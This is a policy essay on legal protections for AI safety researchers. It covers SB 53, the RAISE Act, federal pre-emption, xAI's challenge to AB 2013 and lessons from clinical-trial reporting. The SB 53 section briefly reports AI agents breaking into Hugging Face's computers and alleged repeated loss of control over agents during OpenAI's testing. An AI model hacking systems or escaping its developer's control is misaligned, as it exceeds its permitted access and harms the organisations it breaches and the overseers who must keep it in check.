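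Anthropic, which already had voluntary safeguards, supported the bill. It told legislators that without such a law, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Critics of voluntary safeguards make a similar argument.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They argued that existing whistleblower law was strong and had clearer limits because it concerned illegal acts. They called the bill's standard of "specific and substantial danger" subjective, especially in research, where experts may disagree about what is risky. They also feared that criminals or foreign governments could steal the confidential risk summaries from the state.

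The objection about subjectivity has some merit, since a company cannot know in advance which scientific disagreement will be reported to the attorney general. But a report starts an inquiry without deciding who is right. Protecting only reports of illegal acts would also be inadequate in a new field, where the most serious danger may not yet be illegal.

### Reports and enforcement since January 2026

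Nobody outside the government knows how many employees have used the new protection. The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined information. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a similar summary of safety incidents on the same date.

The first public accusation of a breach came from an outside group, the Midas Project, which alleged in February that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

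In September the group alleged at least three violations. Under the framework it published in May, OpenAI was to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. Forlini found no such ratings for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says that policy includes no assessment for loss of control.

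The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise because the promise was specific and the ratings should have been public. Outsiders could not have checked a promise about a private test, so enforcing it would probably have required an insider. The maximum penalty of $3 million for three violations is unlikely to trouble a company of OpenAI's size, but a court finding that it broke its safety promises might.

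SB 53's reporting threshold is another weakness. California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The agents broke into computers, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer can count without injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener now says Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower law.

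The law might still have protected an employee who warned the attorney general about the tests beforehand. Staff can report a danger before it causes harm, while a company usually has to report only afterwards. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect either a catastrophe on the law's scale or a breach of OpenAI's framework.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California sued the company on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The opening page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair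 competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power can struggle to learn what a company's researchers already know, which is a good reason to protect researchers who would report it.

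### Proposed amendments

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but they would not give researchers any new right to speak.

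LawAI also recommended changes to the incident-reporting rules in October. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 27 October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session. Newsom has signed separate laws on independent audits, but no amendment extending SB 53's whistleblower protection appears to have passed.

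### New York, Congress and the European Union

California's law has influenced other states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers. Whistleblower protection varies more, and some of the broadest comes from laws not written for AI.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Who may receive it |
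|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the most serious risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or covered colleagues able to act |
| New York's general labour law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
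| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to serious danger, and security lapses that expose AI technology to theft | Federal agencies, Congress, and people inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, former staff, contractors and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |

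New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed it. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the act contains no special protection for whistleblowers. New York's general labour law largely makes up for this. That law also weakens the trade groups' complaint about vague terms, because it already applies a very similar test to employers in every industry.

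Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties, including Democrat Chris Coons. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led a matching bill in the House, and the National Whistleblower Center backed the proposal. The bill would let employees complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, where they could win back their jobs and receive double their lost pay. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

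The European Union has gone further on public disclosure. Its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. Staff can report directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. Staff can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. If an employer punishes someone who has made such a report or disclosure, the employer must prove that it did so for another reason.

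Even the directive protects only disclosures about breaches of law, so a company could still block an accurate paper about a lawful but unpleasant effect of its product. The directive also works through the laws of member states, and may do little for a researcher whose employer and workplace are in San Francisco.

### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, SB 53 and other state AI laws. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies release the same model nationwide and should not have to satisfy fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting forms. They say the cost would be hardest on smaller developers, and that conflicting state rules could slow American companies in competition with China. They also object that California can in effect set national policy for people who don't vote there.

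Companies that accept state regulation often still prefer a single federal standard. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for federal regulation. California followed similar reasoning when it used SB 53 to override local rules on catastrophic AI risk, so that companies would not face a different law in every city.

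Opponents reply that a patchwork of state laws is better than no law at all, which would be the result if Congress displaced state laws without replacing them. Staff could then lose a legal right to report danger and be able to report only what their company allows. New York also rewrote its law to resemble California's, so the states' laws conflict less than supporters of preemption suggest. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own.

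Conflicting technical standards are a much better reason for federal pre-emption than differing whistleblower laws. Testing one model in several incompatible ways may be expensive for a developer, but it can easily refrain from punishing an employee who writes to an attorney general. Congress could set one national standard for testing and still let states protect people who report that a company has broken it.

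Congress has so far resisted the broadest proposals to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 remains in force. By its own terms, however, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could end the protection for California's researchers without the state's agreement.

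## xAI's lawsuit against California: trade secrets and compelled disclosure

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California to block Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. AB 2013 doesn't cover researchers or their findings, but a company could make the same arguments against a law that required it to publish research. If courts accept these arguments, legislatures will have fewer ways to give researchers a legal right to the independence that now depends on their company's permission.

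### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if Californians can use them and the developer released them in 2022 or later. Unlike SB 53, it applies to companies of any size. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics, which come down to:

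- where the data came from, who owns them, what types they are and roughly how many there are;
- how the data serve the system's purpose;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them;
- when the developer collected and first used them, and whether it also used synthetic data, which computers generate.

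Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and California's Justice Department has requested money to do so. No enforcement action appears to be public.

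The summaries could help outside researchers as well as customers. A group of AI researchers told the appeals court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One of their examples was benchmark contamination, in which a model scores well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

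### What xAI withheld and what its rivals published

The day after it sued, xAI published a limited disclosure. It names broad categories of data, such as public internet data and material from third parties. The company withheld the specific sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning and refining them, which it considers trade secrets.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains why such details could matter. Many developers might train a legal model on documents from the courts' own websites, but one that also uses a less obvious archive could gain an advantage. If that developer had to name the archive, its rivals could go and collect the same documents. xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" whose main beneficiaries would be competitors.

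OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began in about 2018. Its list of sources looks much like the one xAI published. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both companies' disclosures as general, OpenAI's particularly so.

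This similarity weakens xAI's case, because if California accepts OpenAI's summary, xAI can presumably comply with an equally general one and keep its secrets. But a summary vague enough to protect every secret may tell customers very little, which is a problem for the state. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), California has not promised not to enforce the law against xAI, and the judge decided that this gave the company enough reason to fear enforcement to bring the case.

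### When forced disclosure takes a company's property

California and federal law define trade secrets similarly, as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has tried to protect. Even a new combination of public information can qualify. xAI says it makes employees sign confidentiality terms, limits who can open each dataset and for how long, and runs exercises that simulate a break-in.

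The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell pesticides. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use them when considering competitors' products. The Court decided that the data could be property, but that Monsanto's rights depended on what protection the law gave the data when the company submitted them.

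| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency could disclose safety data | No, because Monsanto accepted those terms in order to sell its products |

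A footnote in *Monsanto* is especially useful for research independence because it distinguishes between two ways disclosure can hurt a company. A trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors, so a taking occurs when disclosure lets competitors use the information. If disclosure instead reveals a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the Court said, the lost profits are not a taking of a trade secret. The same distinction arises with Google DeepMind's papers.

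The government automatically commits a taking when it seizes property or gives others access to it. Otherwise, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. xAI argues that AB 2013 is a taking under both tests. It says a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so forced publication takes all of it. It also says it began building models in March 2023, ten months before legislators introduced the bill, and could not have expected to lose its secrets.

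Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, xAI has a stronger claim for data it gathered before AB 2013 than for data it gathered afterwards. But it might still have a claim for the later data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling an ordinary product, in that case raisins, is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. No court has decided whether an AI model is more like an ordinary product or a dangerous pesticide.

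California answers that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to reveal. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use".

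xAI may be able to repair this weakness. Courts can receive confidential evidence under seal, so a company can describe a secret to the judge without informing its rivals.

Federal appeals courts have ruled both for and against earlier state disclosure laws. In 2002 the court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain large price rises. In that case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judges Koh and Bea (2025) disagreed about free speech but agreed that the companies' takings claim failed. Oregon lets companies mark information as a trade secret and publishes it only if the public interest requires. The state had never published any information marked this way, although the companies'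 trade association said that its members and other manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023.

xAI's best reply to the Oregon decision is that AB 2013 has no procedure for marking trade secrets. California could probably remove most of that objection by adding one, since SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets.

### When the state can make a company speak

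The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and it covers statements of fact as well as opinions. Courts use one of three tests to judge a disclosure law, and the choice of test determines how strong the state's justification must be.

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
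| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as information for customers | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden |

The easiest test for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio required such advertisements to mention that the clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld this rule because omitting that fact could mislead people and the lawyer had little constitutional interest in withholding it.

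*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that approach. California had required centres that oppose abortion to display a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The notice probably failed even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have advertised its services itself.

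In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on disputed political questions.

The Oregon drug case had the opposite outcome because prices, costs and the reasons for a price rise are information about a product on sale. Judge Bea thought explaining a pricing strategy went beyond such information. The majority replied that the state would accept an answer as simple as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return".

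xAI says that AB 2013 belongs with *NIFLA* and *X Corp.* It argues that the law discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts some kinds of AI and because supporters hoped it would expose biased data. It also says that customers care how well a model performs, not what went into it. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

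Judge Bernal mostly agreed with the state. He noted that the remark about biased data came from a labour federation, not the statute or a legislator. He also thought a customer might reasonably want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He therefore treated the summaries as commercial speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny, he found, xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that California could have asked for less.

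Finally, xAI claims that AB 2013 is too vague because a developer can't tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". The judge rejected this for now. The law lists what a summary must contain, and xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. The objection about length still seems fair, and official guidance would largely resolve it.

### The appeal

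xAI, by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the main case, so the constitutional claims remain undecided, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

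Forrest's question is a good one, because if anything that might interest a customer counts as commercial information, a state could ask for almost anything. The Oregon decision partly answers it by repeating the rule that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not enough. Oregon also wanted to help buyers negotiate with better-informed sellers, and was a major buyer itself.

The Supreme Court may change the rules first, because the drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon decision. In June the Court requested the federal government's views, according to *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026), but no reply appears to be public. xAI filed a brief supporting the drug companies. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which represents clients in such cases, also supports them in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’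 Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026). He objects that disclosure laws look cheap because the companies bear the cost, and he compares the effect of Oregon's law to corporate espionage.

A broad victory for xAI on free speech could endanger other AI laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A win based on vagueness or trade secrets would probably do less damage. Opponents of the suit told Transformer they expect California to win but worry that repeated requests for injunctions could keep suspending new laws while models improve. Free-speech advocates are divided. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally defends speakers against the government, argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws can help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

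### Three ways to protect a research finding

Suppose a company's researchers find that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of conversations about medicines. A legislature could require the company to publish the finding, bar it from punishing an employee who publishes it, or require it to show the finding to a reviewer who would keep it confidential. No court has ruled on any of these mandates for AI research, so whether they would survive a legal challenge has to be inferred from cases about other subjects.

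| Mandate | Who has to speak | What happens to any trade secret in the research |
|---|---|---|
| The company must publish findings | The company, to everyone | Lost, unless the law allows redaction |
| The company may not punish an employee who publishes | Nobody, because the employee chooses to | Lost if the employee reveals it |
| The company must show findings to a confidential reviewer | The company, to one recipient | Kept, if the reviewer keeps it |

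Requiring the company to publish would face the strongest objections. The 3% figure is a fact about a product on sale, so a court that followed Judge Bernal would probably treat it as commercial speech. A broader conclusion, such as whether the chatbot damages democracy, would look more like the reports in *X Corp.* If only the company's staff use a model, a finding about it doesn't help customers choose a product. The state would then have to justify the requirement on public safety grounds and might face strict scrutiny. This is a serious gap, given Apollo's warning about unreleased models.

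The trade-secret objection to the same duty is weaker than it appears. The *Monsanto* footnote suggests that a company can't demand payment merely because customers learn of a danger. The company could still object if it had to publish the training data or methods behind the result, but a law that let it withhold those details would probably avoid most of the problem. Passing the law before the company did the research would also help, because the company couldn't then claim to have relied on secrecy.

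Free speech is a much weaker objection to a ban on punishing employees for speaking, because the employee decides whether to speak and what to say. The company can publish a reply. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection from law schools that had to admit military recruiters, because letting the recruiters in did not stop the schools from disagreeing with them. A company would have a better argument if the law required it to put its name on the employee's paper or host the paper on its website.

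Trade secrets are the main difficulty for this second mandate, because an employee who publishes a secret destroys it as completely as the state would by disclosing it. A legislature could forbid the company to fire the researcher but let it sue over any secret the paper revealed. The company would keep its property, but the fear of a lawsuit could still silence the researcher. Immunity for everything an employee publishes would remove that fear, but it would also strengthen the company's claim that the state had taken its property. Immunity for findings about harm, but not for methods, seems easier to defend. A state probably couldn't grant even this narrower immunity in full, because it can't cancel a company's right to sue under federal trade-secret law.

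That line is still open to dispute, because trade-secret law can protect knowledge of what does not work, which would save a competitor from repeating failed experiments. A company might therefore claim that a study of its chatbot's mistakes is a trade secret. That claim would be reasonable for a list of failed fixes, but not for the mere fact that the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Confidential review raises the fewest constitutional problems. A company doesn't lose a trade secret by showing it to someone who must keep it, such as a supplier who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer would also have to avoid using the information to help a competitor, because that too could be a taking under *Monsanto*. On speech, the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to reports to the government only if they require a political or ideological statement, according to Part of the Appeal's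 *What you don't know can hurt you*. Reporting the 3% figure would not require such a statement. If the reviewer could search the company's records at will, the company might also object under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, so the law should let it challenge a demand before an independent judge.

The legally safest mandate can therefore also leave the public knowing the least. The public would learn more if the reviewer could publish a conclusion without the secret evidence, as METR did in its work at Anthropic. Because the reviewer would be writing in its own words, the company would have little basis to object that the state had forced it to speak.

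Research independence depends most on the second mandate, because it protects a researcher's choice to publish. If the duty to publish falls on the company instead, managers can write the paper. xAI's case does not directly threaten a law protecting researchers, since AB 2013 regulates what companies must disclose, not how they treat their staff.

### The compromise in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

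Congress settled part of this conflict in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The law lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets, but it also gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in court filings made under seal.

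A researcher who suspects that a company is deceiving customers about its chatbot could therefore send internal test results to a regulator, or show them to a lawyer and ask whether the company has broken the law. The immunity applies even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors. An employer that omits it can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from the person who signed the agreement.

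The protection has gaps even for people who stay within these limits. It doesn't forbid firing them, excuse breaking into files, or clearly prevent a lawsuit for breach of contract. The employee may also have to prove that the conditions apply. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to throw out a company's suit against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have enough facts about what they contained and how he meant to use them.

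The immunity doesn't cover publication because it protects only confidential disclosures. If a report to an official is mistaken, the company still has its secret, but it can't recover one that has been published. The immunity also requires a suspected breach of law, so it wouldn't cover a researcher who revealed secrets to expose a danger that is legal. It also doesn't cover disclosure to an outside evaluator such as METR, unless the evaluator receives the information on behalf of an official or lawyer.

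Congress could add approved evaluators to the list without abandoning the compromise, provided that they had to keep the secrets they received.

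## Clinical trials: what a legal duty to publish results achieved

Since 2007, US law has required companies, universities and others who run certain clinical trials to publish the results, favourable or not. This is the best-measured case of legally required publication, because a public register lets anyone count the missing results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, has apparently never fined anyone for breaking the law, but most trials the law covers now have published results.

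### How unpublished trials misled doctors

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the FDA in advance and hand over the results, but doctors mostly read journals. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials, which had enrolled more than 12,000 patients, with what journals had published. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their figures.

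| | Trials the FDA judged positive | Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 38 | 36 |
| Published | 37 | 14 |
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 out of 51, or 94%. The FDA had counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51%. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

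Some negative trials were published as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one that had turned out better, according to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*.

The comparison is convincing because it follows the same trials through two sets of records, so differences between drugs or patients can't explain the gap. It can't show how much of the gap came from companies withholding papers and how much from journals preferring positive results. Reporting to a regulator was no substitute for publication, since the FDA had the negative results all along and doctors still prescribed without them. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, because staff may report a danger to the attorney general but not to the public.

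### What the law requires

Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in 2007, a few months before Turner's comparison appeared. People disagreed for years about which trials it covered, until a detailed rule settled most of the disagreement in January 2017.

The duty applies to trials that assign people to a treatment, have a link to the United States and study a drug, biological product or medical device that the FDA regulates. It leaves out the earliest drug trials (phase 1), small feasibility studies of devices, and research that only observes patients. The organisation that runs the trial, called the sponsor, is usually responsible for two steps:

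1. It registers the trial on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and states the main outcome it will measure.
2. It posts summary results there within a year of the primary completion date, when the last participant is examined for the main outcome. The results go into standard tables covering who took part, what happened on each planned outcome, and what harm participants suffered. The sponsor must also post the trial's protocol and its plan for the statistics.

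Publishing a journal article doesn't satisfy the duty. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, from the Bennett Institute team at Oxford that monitors compliance, explains that articles are often less complete than the results tables the law requires, particularly on safety.

A company testing a product that the FDA has not yet approved, or a new use of an approved product, can delay posting its results by up to two more years. If approval comes sooner, the results are due within 30 days of it. The company can therefore keep its results from rivals while it waits for approval, but it must post them when the delay ends, even if the product fails. Google DeepMind's reported six-month wait for "strategic" papers is much shorter, but the company can still refuse to publish them afterwards.

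The maximum fine is $15,107 a day for each trial, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* (2026). Fines can begin 30 days after a formal notice, so a sponsor that ignored the notice for a year beyond that could owe about $5.5 million for one trial.

All these duties fall on the sponsor, so a company scientist gains no right to publish and no protection from dismissal. But the sponsor has less room to shape the message than in its own paper, because it must fill in fixed tables and report the outcome it named at the start.

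### How many sponsors comply

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) provides the most thorough count. It used repeated downloads of the entire register between March 2018 and September 2019 to identify all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2017 rule. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of these trials on time and 63.8% overall, leaving 1,523 unreported. The median time from completion to reporting was 424 days, 59 more than the 365 allowed. Another 666 trials, about one in seven of those past the one-year mark, had permission to report later.

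Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside the federal government, after adjustment for differences between the trials. The US government reported the smallest share of its trials on time, at 31.4%. Deliberate concealment is therefore unlikely to explain most of the missing results, since government agencies and universities seldom have a product to protect. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026), Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who write for a blog on FDA law, likewise blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible for reporting. However, DeVito and colleagues also found that once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Companies may be deliberately withholding unfavorable results from some of those trials.

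Reporting seems to have improved since. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) said 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results posted. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker that puts the figure at 21.5%, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 count. Part of the improvement may only reflect the extra time sponsors of older trials have had in which to report. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) also points out that the FDA didn't say which years it examined.

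Trials outside the mandate give some idea of how often researchers would report results without it. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, and found summary results on the register for 46%. It compares this with 77% for trials under a federal mandate, and concludes that mandates seem to help even when nobody imposes fines. That is probably right, but the two groups differ in other ways. Drug companies often have staff to handle regulatory filings, which a professor running a small study may lack.

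### Enforcement without fines

The FDA first sends a sponsor a "pre-notice" and allows 30 days for a correction. If it then finds a violation, it can issue a formal notice, and after another 30 days it can impose a fine. Wicks and Clissold report that by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In October it sent noncompliance letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). An FDA letter to Duchesnay about "potential noncompliance" concerns a trial of its nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

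The fines column in the FDA's public list of notices was empty in July 2026. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, knew of no fines by November. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a group that works for access to treatment, had petitioned the FDA to start imposing them. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion.

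One reason is that applying the law takes a lot of work. Whether it covers a trial can depend on facts that are confidential in the register, such as whether the trial is part of an application to the FDA, so officials have to check the files one trial at a time. On 30 March 2026 the agency tried an easier approach, sending automated reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the *New York Times* that the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this" and fine people. There appears to be no public count of the results posted since the reminders.

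A sponsor can't withdraw the legal duty to publish trial results, and only Congress can repeal it. But the FDA can, on its own, make the penalty meaningless by never imposing it. This weakens the argument that law is safer than a company's permission, at least where one agency is solely responsible for enforcement. Outsiders have had some success in court. A journalist and a former FDA official sued the government, and in February 2020 a federal judge ruled that the duty also covered many trials from 2007 to 2017 that officials had excused.

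Even so, the law had some effect. Sponsors posted most of their results when they faced almost no risk of a fine. They may have respected the law, feared a future crackdown, or been embarrassed to appear on a public list of offenders. DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor compliance they found to weak enforcement. That is plausible, but their study couldn't test it because every sponsor faced the same lax regulator.

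### Whether the published evidence became more honest

Posting results is useful only if it gives doctors a more accurate picture of the drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind the approval of neuropsychiatric drugs from 2005 to 2014. Companies had posted results on the register for 10 of the 101 trials from before the Act applied, and for all 41 trials afterwards. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. All six later trials without a positive result appeared in a journal, one of them with a misleading interpretation.

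The change in posting is too large to be due to chance. The change in journal publication is less certain because it rests on only six trials. At the old publication rate, there would still have been about an 8% chance that all six were published. Leading medical journals had also begun to refuse unregistered trials in 2005, so the Act may not be the only cause of the improvement. These companies were also seeking approval from the agency that enforces the law, which gave them an unusually strong reason to obey it.

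Registering a trial may matter as much as posting its results. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing, they have about a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. They can then present that outcome as the purpose of the study, unless they have already publicly registered a different one.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, and found a pattern that fits this explanation. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve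 of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so without registration researchers might have reported them as successes.

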